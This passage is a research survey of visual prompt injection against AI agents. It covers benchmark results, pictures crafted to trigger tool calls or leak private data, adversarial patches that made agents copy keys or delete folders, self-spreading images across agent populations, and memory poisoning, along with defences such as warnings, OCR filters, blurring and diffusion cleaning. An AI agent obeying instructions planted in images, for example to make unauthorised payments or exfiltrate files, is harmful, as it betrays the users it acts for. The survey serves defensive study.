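The browser agents could also read the instruction as text in the page's HTML, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the picture. DeepSeek-V3 can't process images, yet it started on the attacker's task about as often as GPT-5. The figures for the agents that controlled a whole computer are better evidence about pictures, because those agents worked from screenshots.

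Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears in both groups, and on the three sites with pop-ups it was much safer when it controlled the whole computer. Cao and colleagues credit the defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. The modality gap may also have helped, and the two groups faced different test cases. On Messenger, Claude was less safe when it controlled the whole computer, so neither the defences nor the screenshots protected it reliably.

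Attacks worked better when the instruction resembled the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro started on the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. An agent already writing emails may treat one more as part of the job. By the same reasoning, a card about gift wrapping should be more likely to work on a shopping agent than a card about deleting files.

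An unfinished attack can also do harm. Some agents uploaded a private file but didn't then follow the instruction to delete it, which counts as an attempt, not a success.

### The same pages a year later

All the models tested in VPI-Bench are now old. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran 25 VPI-Bench cases on each of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model took a step towards the attacker's goal in 3 of the 25. Across both models, this happened in 1 of 30 runs with a pop-up and 5 of 20 with an email or chat message. In most of these six runs, the agent went to an outside website but got no further than its login page, so the rate of completed attacks was lower.

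This is a large improvement on the older models, but 25 cases are too few to say how large. Finding 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The pages had also been public for a year, and Saban used them unchanged, whereas a real attacker could write new ones. Saban's software normally gives the agent a text outline of the page as well as a screenshot, so the results may depend partly on that text.

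A model that resists attacks on web pages may not resist them in other kinds of work. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of Saban's hand-written text attacks in 140 valid multi-step browser trials. But when Sonnet 4.6 worked as a coding agent and loaded a file of instructions for a programming task, the most successful malicious file worked in all 40 trials. These attacks used text, so they don't show what a picture would do.

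### When the attacker can keep trying

A low success rate per attempt may still be enough for someone who can try often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked many different models. For agents that operate computers, 3.13% of the attackers' chats ended in success. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are for prompt injection in general, not for pictures specifically. If each attempt had an independent 1.1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

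1 − 0.989^100 ≈ 67%

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once may fail every time. An attacker could do better than this figure by learning from each failure, or worse by repeating the same mistake.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested an attack that uses only a picture. The user asks a specific question about an image, such as a form or a receipt. The attacker controls only that image and cannot change the user's words, the developer's instructions, the list of tools or the earlier conversation. The attacker has no access to the model's internals but can learn by sending the model pictures beforehand and seeing how it responds.

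The attack had two possible goals. One was to make the model reveal a personal detail from an invented user profile that the developer's instructions told it to keep private. The other was to make it issue a tool call chosen by the attacker, with the exact function name and arguments. A reply that only described the call didn't count as a success.

Earlier attacks did poorly under these conditions. Three of them use openly available models to calculate pixel changes that are meant to work on closed models too. Two of these had a 0% success rate on every model for both goals, and the third never exceeded 10%. Writing a plain-language instruction on the picture, as in VPI-Bench, succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. The table compares that method with the researchers' own attack.

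| Model | Tool call: plain written instruction | Tool call: Chen and colleagues' attack | Private detail: Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The attack's success rate was at least 47% on the three commercial models and at least 82% on the three open-weight ones. A developer who had tested Claude Opus 4.7 only with the earlier methods would have seen no successes and might have concluded that pictures were harmless.

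The plain instructions succeeded much less often here than on VPI-Bench's web pages. The models here are newer, the instruction was only in the picture, and success required one exact call. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The high figures apply to pictures prepared for a known model and a known request. When Chen and colleagues tested pictures prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 on other models, the success rate for tool calls was 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they kept the model the same but changed the user's request and the rest of the picture, the rates were 30% and 56%. A seller who posts a teapot photo usually knows neither the buyer's model nor the exact request, and would probably succeed less often than in either test.

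In this test, a correct tool call counted as a success, even if it would have had no effect. A real product might ask the user for confirmation or refuse the call. Chen and colleagues also showed that a picture sent with a text message could make a deployed agent take a harmful action its owner had not requested.

### How much is lost along the way

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks produce the intended model output but then fail to have a real effect. They put a specially calculated patch, with no readable instruction, in a fixed place on a web page. Five small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) acted as agents that could see the page and use a terminal. The researchers had full access to each model and prepared a separate patch for it.

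The tests combined 15 harmful goals, two kinds of web page and four harmless user requests, which gave 120 cases per model and 600 in total. The goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file, deleting a folder and stopping a service. All the tests ran on isolated machines.

The study uses three measures. The first counts a case if the model's output contains the complete target command. The second counts it if the agent's parser recognizes the output as the intended action. The third counts it only if a check of the machine afterwards shows the intended change, for example the copied key in the attacker's folder.

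| Model | Target command in the output | Parser recognizes the action | Intended change happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The totals behind the last row are 507, 282 and 122 cases. If every case that passed a later check had also passed the earlier ones, the overall success rate breaks down as

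122/600 = 507/600 × 282/507 × 122/282 ≈ 0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 ≈ 0.203

A little over half of the target commands became recognized actions, and fewer than half of those actions had the intended effect. Measuring only the model's output would have given a success rate about four times too high. But the actual rate of 20.3% is still serious when success means that an attacker has a copy of someone's private key.

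The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes, and without it the success rate falls to 11.5%. UI-TARS produced the target command every time but never caused the intended change. In a separate trial for VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues also found that UI-TARS was vulnerable to attack but not capable enough to complete the attacker's tasks.

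Many of the failures had little to do with safety. Some models surrounded the command with explanations that the parser couldn't use, clicked in the wrong place or typed into the wrong window. Others kept inspecting the page or went back to the user's task. Better computer skills would reduce these mistakes, which could raise the third measure even if the model became no more obedient.

An agent may also carry out an attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task. In one run, the user wanted help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, and then returned to the installation as if nothing had happened. A test that only checks whether the agent finished the user's task would count this run as a success.

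The researchers also moved one patch around the page. It produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials in its original position, but in none of the 96 trials across eight other positions. The 20.3% rate therefore depends on the picture reaching the agent in the right place and essentially unchanged. Cropping or redrawing it would probably bring the rate close to zero. A line of readable text, unlike the calculated patch, could still work after much larger changes.

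### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

There appears to be no public experiment in which an ordinary image generator or editor produces a picture containing an instruction and a separate agent then carries it out. Several studies cover parts of this sequence.

The closest study is *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses a diffusion model to make pictures for an advertisement or a product listing and leaves the rest of the web page unchanged. The pictures look ordinary but steer the next action that a web agent proposes. For SeeAct, one of the agents, the attack also targets the step where the model describes its next action in words, before a second step turns the description into a click. But the attacker runs the generator and adjusts its output with full access to the agent's model, so the experiment provides little evidence about pictures from a marketplace's own editor.

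Other studies test whether a generated picture can get a model to choose it over others. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) used pictures made with Stable Diffusion and reports a 100% success rate in getting three open models to select them from a group, without access to the models' internals. Cherep and colleagues found that just asking a commercial image editor to make a picture more appealing raised the chance that a model would choose it by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. In a shop, such a choice could lead directly to a purchase, but the models in these tests had no means of buying anything. The pictures also contained no instructions.

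Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, also used an image generator, but the agent never saw the generated picture. The attacker used it as a pattern for altering an ordinary photo and added malicious text as well. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), text in an input picture changes an image-editing agent's plan for its next edit. This case does not include a second agent that reads the edited picture.

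*Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) describes an existing agent that asks an image generator for pictures, such as a floor plan, to help it solve problems. The software then adds each picture to the conversation as a message from the user. If a picture contained an unwanted instruction, the agent would receive it under the same label as a real request from the user.

The full chain is plausible because image editors can carry marks from one picture to another, models can obey writing in pictures, and agents can turn a picture's influence into an exact action. Its success rate is unknown, and multiplying figures from different studies won't give it. In the work by Sun, Hon and colleagues, for example, a hidden logo appeared after editing in 44.4% of cases. That figure can't be multiplied by Chen and colleagues' 47%, because the logo contained no instruction and nobody sent Chen and colleagues'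 pictures through an editor.

Multiplying the two figures could mislead even if both were for cards with instructions. Suppose half of all cards survive editing and an agent obeys half of the cards it sees in unedited photos. The chain succeeds 50% of the time if the agent obeys the same cards that survive, perhaps because they are large and clear, but never if only the cards it ignores survive. The product, 25%, is correct only if surviving and being obeyed are unrelated.

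If the pictures, the agent and the requests stay the same, the whole chain can't succeed more often than its least successful stage. To find the actual success rate, researchers would have to send the same pictures through an editor and then to an agent with working tools, recording each picture's result at every stage.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Criminals have already used prompt injection against agents. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes two active campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Malicious websites contained hidden instructions that led agents to make unauthorized payments and trust fake sites. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so Zscaler's own findings are more reliable for details. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company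 Palo Alto Networks, also reports prompt injection through real web pages.

The OECD entry doesn't mention pictures, and there seems to be no confirmed public case in which an instruction inside a picture made an agent act. One likely reason is that attackers with their own website can put the instruction in its text, which usually works better. A picture is more useful to someone who can upload a photo to another company's site but can't change the page around it.

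Such a case could also be hard to recognize. If an agent's log contains only text, an investigator might find the command that copied a file but not the picture that prompted it. Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend logging screenshots, the agent's actions and the resulting changes to the machine, so that investigators can trace a command back to what the agent saw.

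## Can one picture spread from agent to agent or stay in memory?

A shopping agent that obeys the card in the teapot photo may add gift wrapping to one order. The harm would be greater if the agent passed the photo to other agents that also obeyed it, or remembered the request and applied it to later orders. Researchers have studied both cases, but they gave the agents altered pictures without an image editor in between.

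### One image in a population of agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that a picture could spread like an infection. It simulated a population of chatting agents that all ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Each agent had its own name and personality, a record of its last three exchanges, and an album of ten pictures.

In every round, the software paired the agents at random and made one of each pair the questioner. The questioner wrote a short plan for the conversation, and CLIP picked the picture in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner then sent this picture with a question. The other agent answered and saved the picture in its own album, replacing the oldest one.

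An altered picture could spread only if agents picked it regardless of their plan, and if it made the questioner ask a harmful question and the other agent give a harmful answer. The researchers computed such a picture using full access to LLaVA and CLIP. They counted an agent as infected only if it produced the exact harmful text they had chosen.

With 256 agents and one starting carrier, 88% to 94% of the agents had produced the text at least once by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. An attacker compromising one agent at a time would have reached an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

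The largest simulation had a million agents, and nearly all became infected before round 32. To reduce computation, the researchers started that run with the picture in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their equation, starting with one album would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut doesn't change the result much.

In another run, the harmful text was a function call, which almost every agent produced before round 24. The function was a placeholder that printed a message, so the run is evidence that agents can spread a correctly formatted command, but not that the command would have worked on a real system.

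### When the spread dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those for infectious diseases:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the picture, and t is time in rounds. β is the chance that a questioner with the picture passes it to a partner without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The chance that a pair has a questioner with the picture and a partner without it is c(1 − c). The formula divides by 2 because there is one pair for every two agents.

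While carriers are rare, each one creates about β/2 new carriers per round and stops being a carrier with probability γ. The picture therefore dies out unless β is greater than 2γ, in which case the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents carry the picture and β is 0.8. The 500 pairs produce about 500 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 4 new carriers in the first round. If γ is 0.1, one carrier loses the picture, so the total rises to 13 and eventually levels off at 75% of the population. If γ is 0.5, five carriers lose it, so the total falls to 9 and keeps falling towards zero.

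A smaller album raises γ because new pictures push out old ones sooner. In one test, cutting the album from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents infected at round 16 from 85% to 44%. The cut only slowed the spread, and 90% of agents were infected by about round 24.

An agent can carry the picture without producing the harmful text. The researchers calculate the share of infected agents by multiplying c, the share carrying the picture, by α, the chance that a carrier produces the text. In some failed attacks, the picture kept spreading while α fell. The agents often produced similar text instead, so counting only exact matches may understate the harm.

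### How far does the result reach?

The picture can spread between agents that run different models. When half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran another open model, InstructBLIP, nearly all the agents in both groups became infected. But the researchers had access to both models when they prepared the picture, so an attacker would still need to know which models the agents run and have access to the models' internals.

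Plain text written on a picture needs no such access, but in the same simulation it infected no agents. This is weak evidence about current systems, because LLaVA-1.5 is small and old, and some larger models follow printed instructions far more often.

The simulation also passed the picture on as an unchanged file. In one other test, software randomly resized, flipped or compressed the pictures, and the infection still reached about 90% of the agents. But the researchers had prepared the picture for exactly these changes, which all preserve most of the original pixel content.

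Redrawing by an image editor is a harsher test, since the new pixels may not reproduce the calculated pattern. If only a share s of the redrawn copies still worked, β in the equation would become sβ. In the example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the picture would spread only if more than a quarter of the copies worked. Even this may overestimate the spread, since the next agent would redraw an already redrawn picture, and the damage could build up.

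No one appears to have published a test of spread through redrawn pictures. A rough comparison is the text-only worm in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which passed through up to five agents and weakened mainly because the models reworded it.

Real agents also rarely swap pictures with random partners. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) describe a more realistic route in *MIP against Agent*. They altered pictures so that an agent operating a computer would carry out harmful actions after seeing one in a screenshot. If one of those actions was sharing the post containing the picture, other people's agents could see it and share it too. They raise this as a possibility, and their attack again required access to the model's internals.

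### Sending a cure through the population

The infection equation implies that a defence must lower β or raise γ until β is no more than 2γ. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a second altered picture that spreads the same way as the first.

Only a few agents run the defence. Each uses a language model to check its own replies for harmful content. When it finds some, it alters the suspicious picture, or a harmless one from its records, to make a "cure". CLIP ranks the cure above the harmful picture, so other agents pick the cure and pass it on, and it leads them to give ordinary replies. The check was right for about 85% of single replies, but its errors matter less because a spreading picture comes back repeatedly, which gives the defence more chances to catch it.

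In a population of 128 agents, with four of them running the defence, more than 95% of the infected agents recovered. By round 50, at most about 3% were still infected, compared with at least 94% without the defence. But about 90% of the agents had been infected at some point. Late recovery may be acceptable if infection only makes an agent write offensive text, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a password.

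Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker got hold of the cure and altered it further to outrank the original. The second wave infected far fewer agents at its peak. The researchers argue that the defender has an advantage because the cure only has to rank highly, while the attacker's picture has to rank highly and still cause harmful replies. This argument assumes that the defender can compute a cure for the same retrieval system the other agents use.

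### Looking for infection before it spreads

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) has each agent rehearse conversations with itself before it talks to anyone else. The agent takes on several personalities and records which pictures it picks and what it writes. A healthy agent's choices vary with the personality, but an infected agent keeps picking the same picture. *Agent Smith* and *Cowpox*, by contrast, treat infection as something that shows up in real conversations.

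They measure the variety of the chosen pictures with entropy,

E = −Σ P(I) log P(I)

where P(I) is the share of rehearsals in which the agent picked picture I. If four rehearsals lead to four different pictures, E is log 4, or about 1.39. If all four lead to the same picture, E is 0. The defence flags an agent when both this number and the variety of its replies fall below limits taken from healthy agents.

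The defence then looks for the harmful picture. If the agent's replies have just changed sharply, it deletes the newest picture. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting the suspicious parts until they contain no more than three pictures, then deletes those. In a test, this cleaning step removed 97.7% of the harmful pictures and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones.

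Ma and colleagues compared their method with the cure in the same kind of simulation, again with 128 agents. The ranges below cover eight versions of the attack.

| | No defence | Shared cure | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents infected at least once | 100% | about 95% to 100% | 0% to 5.5% |
| Variety of pictures chosen, relative to healthy agents | 27% to 29% | 41% to 60% | 100% |
| Shift in what agents talk about (0 = none) | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.16 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
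| Spread of their conversations (healthy agents: 0.51) | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

Their main criticism of the cure is that it makes the agents' answers alike, because everyone keeps picking the same picture. The figures support this only in part. Agents with the cure chose from far fewer pictures, and their conversations moved away from the usual topics, but those conversations were about as varied as a healthy population's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the cure may lead to monotonous conversations.

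With InternVL2, the variety of chosen pictures over the full run fell to 54% of the healthy level even under the rehearsal method, and to 18% under the cure.

To keep infection rates low, every agent has to run the rehearsals, whereas the cure needed only four of 128. The study reports a time overhead of 2.0 times. An attacker could try to evade the check with a picture that agents pick less often, but agents would then also pass it on less often, which lowers β.

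### A picture that stays in the conversation

A picture can also have a delayed effect on a single agent. A picture that a user uploads usually stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, so it can affect every later answer.

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, altered photos so that a model behaved normally until the user raised a particular topic. In one test, the user asked where a landmark was and then moved on to other subjects. When the user later asked which stock to buy, the model recommended the attacker's choice. The attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns, although the researchers had prepared the photos using conversations of at most eight turns. They counted an attack as successful only if the recommendation had not appeared earlier in the conversation.

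The researchers used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had access to their internals. Starting a new conversation without the photo would end the effect, unless the agent had saved something from the earlier conversation.

### False memories

Many agents keep a store of past conversations, search it when the user asks a question, and add the closest matches to the model's input. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (July 2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque tested whether altered pictures could plant false information in such a store.

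The attacker in their study can slightly change a picture before it reaches the agent, for example by compromising the service that hosts it, but has no access to the agent's model or memory. The researchers calculated the changes on openly available CLIP models and relied on them to work on the agent's model too.

Two attacks use a picture to plant a false memory in an agent. In poisoning, the picture relates to something the user has already discussed, such as a pet dog, and the agent later remembers the wrong breed. In injection, the picture introduces a new topic, so nothing in memory contradicts it. The agent might then wrongly remember that a meal doesn't contain an ingredient the user is allergic to.

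The conversations came from Mem-Gallery, a benchmark in which five fictional people talk to an assistant over many sessions. The table shows success rates for five memory systems using GPT-4o.

| Memory system | What it keeps of a picture | Poisoning | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | The picture | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| MuRAG | The picture | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| NGMemory | The picture | 37.2% | 81.3% |
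| UniversalRAG | The picture | 79.3% | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | Facts written as text | 61.8% | 37.5% |

The study reports average success rates of 61.6% for poisoning and 58.4% for injection. Replacing the user's picture with a genuine picture of the false content worked only slightly better for poisoning, at 67.9%, and no better overall for injection.

The two columns measure success differently. Injection succeeded if the agent's answer contained the false claim, while poisoning succeeded if the answer resembled the attacker's picture. The poisoning rate closely tracks how often the memory system retrieved that picture. Poisoning reduced the number of correct answers by only about 17%, partly because the agent could often find the right answer in the surrounding text.

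The injection figures also seem to come from only 16 questions per memory system, since they are all multiples of one sixteenth. If so, AUGUSTUS and UniversalRAG differ by just two answers. The ranking of the systems is therefore unreliable, but the attack clearly worked on all of them.

A more serious doubt is whether the attack was limited to the picture, as Bouzidi and colleagues present it. Their appendix lists the stored caption among the altered fields, and in its example, the caption of the dog photo names the wrong breed. If the agents could read such captions, some of the attack's success came from text rather than pixels.

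The choice of model made a large difference in one case, UniversalRAG, where poisoning succeeded 6.0% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 76% and 89% of the time on four other models. The memory system retrieved the altered picture about as often for Claude as for the others, so Claude's resistance must have come from how it interpreted the picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 was no safer than GPT-4o against injection, which succeeded 56.3% of the time on both.

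### When the description outlasts the picture

When a user uploads a picture to Mem0, a vision-language model describes it in detail. A language model then breaks the description into short factual sentences, and Mem0 stores only those, not the picture. An altered picture that misleads the vision-language model once can therefore leave a false sentence in memory. Deleting the picture file wouldn't remove that sentence, and the memory would contain no pixels to check later.

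This extra step may also make the attack harder, since the picture has to produce a convincing description as well as match a search. Mem0 did have the lowest injection rate, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stored sentences, because the software could attach the original picture again when a question required it.

The teapot photo wouldn't need a hidden pattern. If the model that describes the photo copies the words on the card, the memory may hold a sentence about adding gift wrapping to every order. Months later, the agent could retrieve that sentence without any sign that a seller wrote it, and might mistake it for the buyer's own preference. Bouzidi and colleagues planted false facts and checked the agents' answers, so how often an agent would act on a stored request like this remains untested.

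Their tests suggest that defences work better before the model describes a picture than after. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and four of the memory systems, blurring the pictures first cut the average injection rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and strong compression cut it to 18.8%. Asking a language model to check the finished descriptions made no difference, because a false description of a meal is as plausible as a true one.

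## Can the picture be screened or cleaned before the agent reads it?

The developer of a shopping agent can't control what sellers put in their photos, but before the model reads a photo, the agent's software can add a warning to the request, search the photo for commands, or alter it so that any commands in it stop working. These defences need no access to the model's internals, unlike repairs to its vision encoder. Their main drawback is that they can also remove or distort details the buyer needs the agent to see.

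### Telling the model to ignore the text

Cheng and colleagues tested the simplest defence, which is to add a sentence before the user's question asking the model to ignore text in the image. When the printed instruction was to answer "sorry", the added sentence cut the instruction's success rate by four fifths on GPT-4o, but by only a quarter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 66.5% to 50.0%. On the three Ovis2 models, printed instructions had succeeded up to 56.1% of the time, and the added sentence reduced every rate to 0.3% or less.

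The "ignore the text" sentence had no consistent effect on the open image generators. Across four generators and six target words, the CLIPScore for the target rose in 13 cases and fell in 11. This is probably because these generators treat a request as a description of the picture to draw, and "ignore the text" doesn't describe anything visible.

Those models are now old. Chen and colleagues tested more specific warnings on newer models, using the pictures they had designed to trigger a tool call. One warning was to treat text in images as data, and the other was to use a tool only if the user asked for it in the current message. The table gives the attack's success rate under these and several other defences.

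| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: text in images is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add extracted text, leaving out suspected commands | 38% | 19% | 46% |
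| The same, with a warning about the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add all extracted text, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Both warnings helped Claude and Gemini a great deal, but the second did almost nothing for GPT-5.5. No defence worked well on all three models. The researchers had prepared the pictures against undefended models, so an attacker who knew about a defence might succeed more often than in these tests.

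A warning also depends on the model recognizing what it should ignore. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents on imitations of ten websites with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. Clicking the pop-up's button opened the attacker's page or downloaded a file, but the address appeared only in the page's code, not in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or downloaded the file.

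With no defence, an agent working only from screenshots fell for the pop-up attack in 92.0% of runs. With warnings taken from three earlier studies, the rate was between 96.5% and 98.7%. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so a stronger one might do better. But several defences in the study stopped nearly all attacks when the pop-up openly stated its malicious purpose, which suggests that much of the problem was its innocent wording, which a card offering gift wrapping also has.

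*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested asking four models to look for suspicious text before answering questions about pictures that contained misleading words. This corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors the words had caused, and it made 2.3% to 13.0% of the previously right answers wrong.

### Extracting the text and checking it

Software can transcribe a picture's lettering with optical character recognition (OCR) and then search the result for commands. Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, built this into a system of several cooperating agents. One of them handles pictures in these steps:

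1. It extracts any visible text with OCR.
2. It reads the file's metadata, the hidden fields that record such things as the camera and date.
3. It uses CLIP to turn each patch of the picture into a vector and looks for anomalies that might indicate hidden content.
4. It gives each patch a trust score based on all three checks, then blurs or blacks out the patches with low scores.

The system records where each piece of content came from and how far to trust it. This record could help with the teapot, because a line from a seller's photo would keep its source label as it passed from agent to agent. The system also checks the assembled prompt again before the main model receives it, and another agent checks the model's output before any tool runs.

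Syed and colleagues report that the system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for a keyword filter, and kept 96% accuracy on harmless tasks. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe the test set. It also doesn't separate results for pictures from those for text, or results for readable commands from those for hidden patterns, so it's unclear how much the picture checks helped.

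OCR alone can't find a payload that has no letters, such as a calculated pixel pattern or a faint logo. It can also miss text that appears only after the picture shrinks, unless it runs on the version the model receives. Syed and colleagues' anomaly check is meant to catch some of these cases, but calculated patterns are difficult to detect. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, a vision-language model used as a detector found at most 52% of one kind of pattern.

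Even when OCR reads every word correctly, the filter still has to decide which words to block. The same study tested filtering on agents that sometimes need to obey signs, such as a vehicle in traffic. The filter blocked every instruction, helpful or misleading, so the agent could no longer follow real signs.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, proposes a more selective filter called TaCo-Guard. OCR locates each piece of text, a language model scores its risk, and the software blurs only the high-scoring regions. This should leave most street signs and price labels readable. But the filter depends on accurate scoring, and the model might rate a request to add gift wrapping as no riskier than a request to keep a door closed.

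The extracted text can cause problems if the software passes it to the agent. Models often obey commands more readily as text than as an image, and *If you're waiting for a sign...* found that some transcribed instructions acted as a second injection. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that received both the extracted text and the original picture. Leaving suspected commands out of the text helped less than including everything between two reminders that it was untrusted, possibly because the model could still see the commands in the picture.

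### Replacing the words

Lu and colleagues tested whether a defence should change how planted text looks or what it says. They took 600 pictures with misleading words and altered only the area around the words. Before any change, two vision-language models answered an average of 57.1% of the questions correctly. Changes to appearance, such as mild blurring, lower contrast or a new font, raised this to 64.6%. Deleting the words, scrambling them or replacing them with neutral ones raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures that had never contained the words.

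Their defence, QuISE, therefore replaces the text. It finds the words that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, each with different replacement words that have nothing to do with the question or the scene. The model answers the question for the original picture (y₀) and for both copies (y₁ and y₂). The final answer is

y = y₁ if y₁ and y₂ are valid and agree, otherwise y₀

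Both copies should lead to the same answer if someone asks what colour the teapot is, but to different answers if someone asks what the label says. When the answers differ, QuISE goes back to the original.

On 8,558 pictures with misleading text, the method corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors the text caused and spoiled about 1% or fewer of the correct answers. Comparing the two copies only partly protects legitimate reading, however. On questions that require reading text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only about 80% of its usual score. With a single altered copy and no comparison, it kept about 40%.

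QuISE would be harder to use with an agent, because two plans for buying a teapot may differ for harmless reasons, while two short answers about colour are easy to compare. If the plans differed, QuISE would return to the one based on the original picture, which includes the seller's card. Lu and colleagues tested misleading words in question answering, not instructions to an agent.

### Blurring, compressing and adding noise

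A developer can also degrade the whole picture without looking for text. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried this in their April 2026 study of harmful requests written in images. They report that two heavy treatments, strong blur and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast, cut the requests' success by 34% to 96%. The table also includes some of the milder treatments.

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
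|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Heavy blur cut the share of requests that worked on Claude by 96%, from 18.0% to 0.7%. The combined treatment cut it by 34% on Qwen, from 43.4% to 28.7%. Noise alone and moderate blur did little. Even after heavy blur, about a quarter of the requests still worked on Mistral and Qwen.

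The study didn't measure how the same treatments affect legitimate content, but blur strong enough to hide a request would also hide other text of the same size, and small print would disappear first. If a seller wrote the card in large letters, the agent might still read the request for gift wrapping but lose the teapot's dimensions.

The effects of milder processing varied widely in Chen and colleagues' tests. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the picture again nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemini.

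### Cleaning out calculated patterns

Degradation makes more sense against payloads without letters, since these may depend on exact pixel values. A diffusion model can go further by burying the pattern in noise and then redrawing the picture. Write x for the original picture, ε for random noise and a for a number between 0 and 1. The noisy version is

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

If an attacker has added a pattern δ to the picture, the noisy version contains only √a · δ, mixed with much stronger noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise and tends to restore things that normally appear in pictures, such as teapots, but not the attacker's pattern. A smaller a removes more of the pattern but also more of the real detail.

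Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion cleaning on an agent that used Qwen3-VL-8B to choose among five products on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The changes were visible, but people could still recognize the product. With diffusion cleaning, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of the attacked pages, and its accuracy on unattacked pages fell by 3 percentage points. With JPEG compression that lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by the same amount, the agent chose correctly on only 40.0% of the attacked pages.

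Cleaning reduced accuracy more for photos with text. Existing cleaners often shrink a picture to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model uses. This lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photos. Lin and colleagues instead cleaned overlapping tiles at full resolution. Accuracy then fell by an average of 10.8 points with a single cleaned copy, and by 4.0 points when the model answered for 20 copies and the most common answer was used. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so 20 copies would take about 28 seconds if made one after another.

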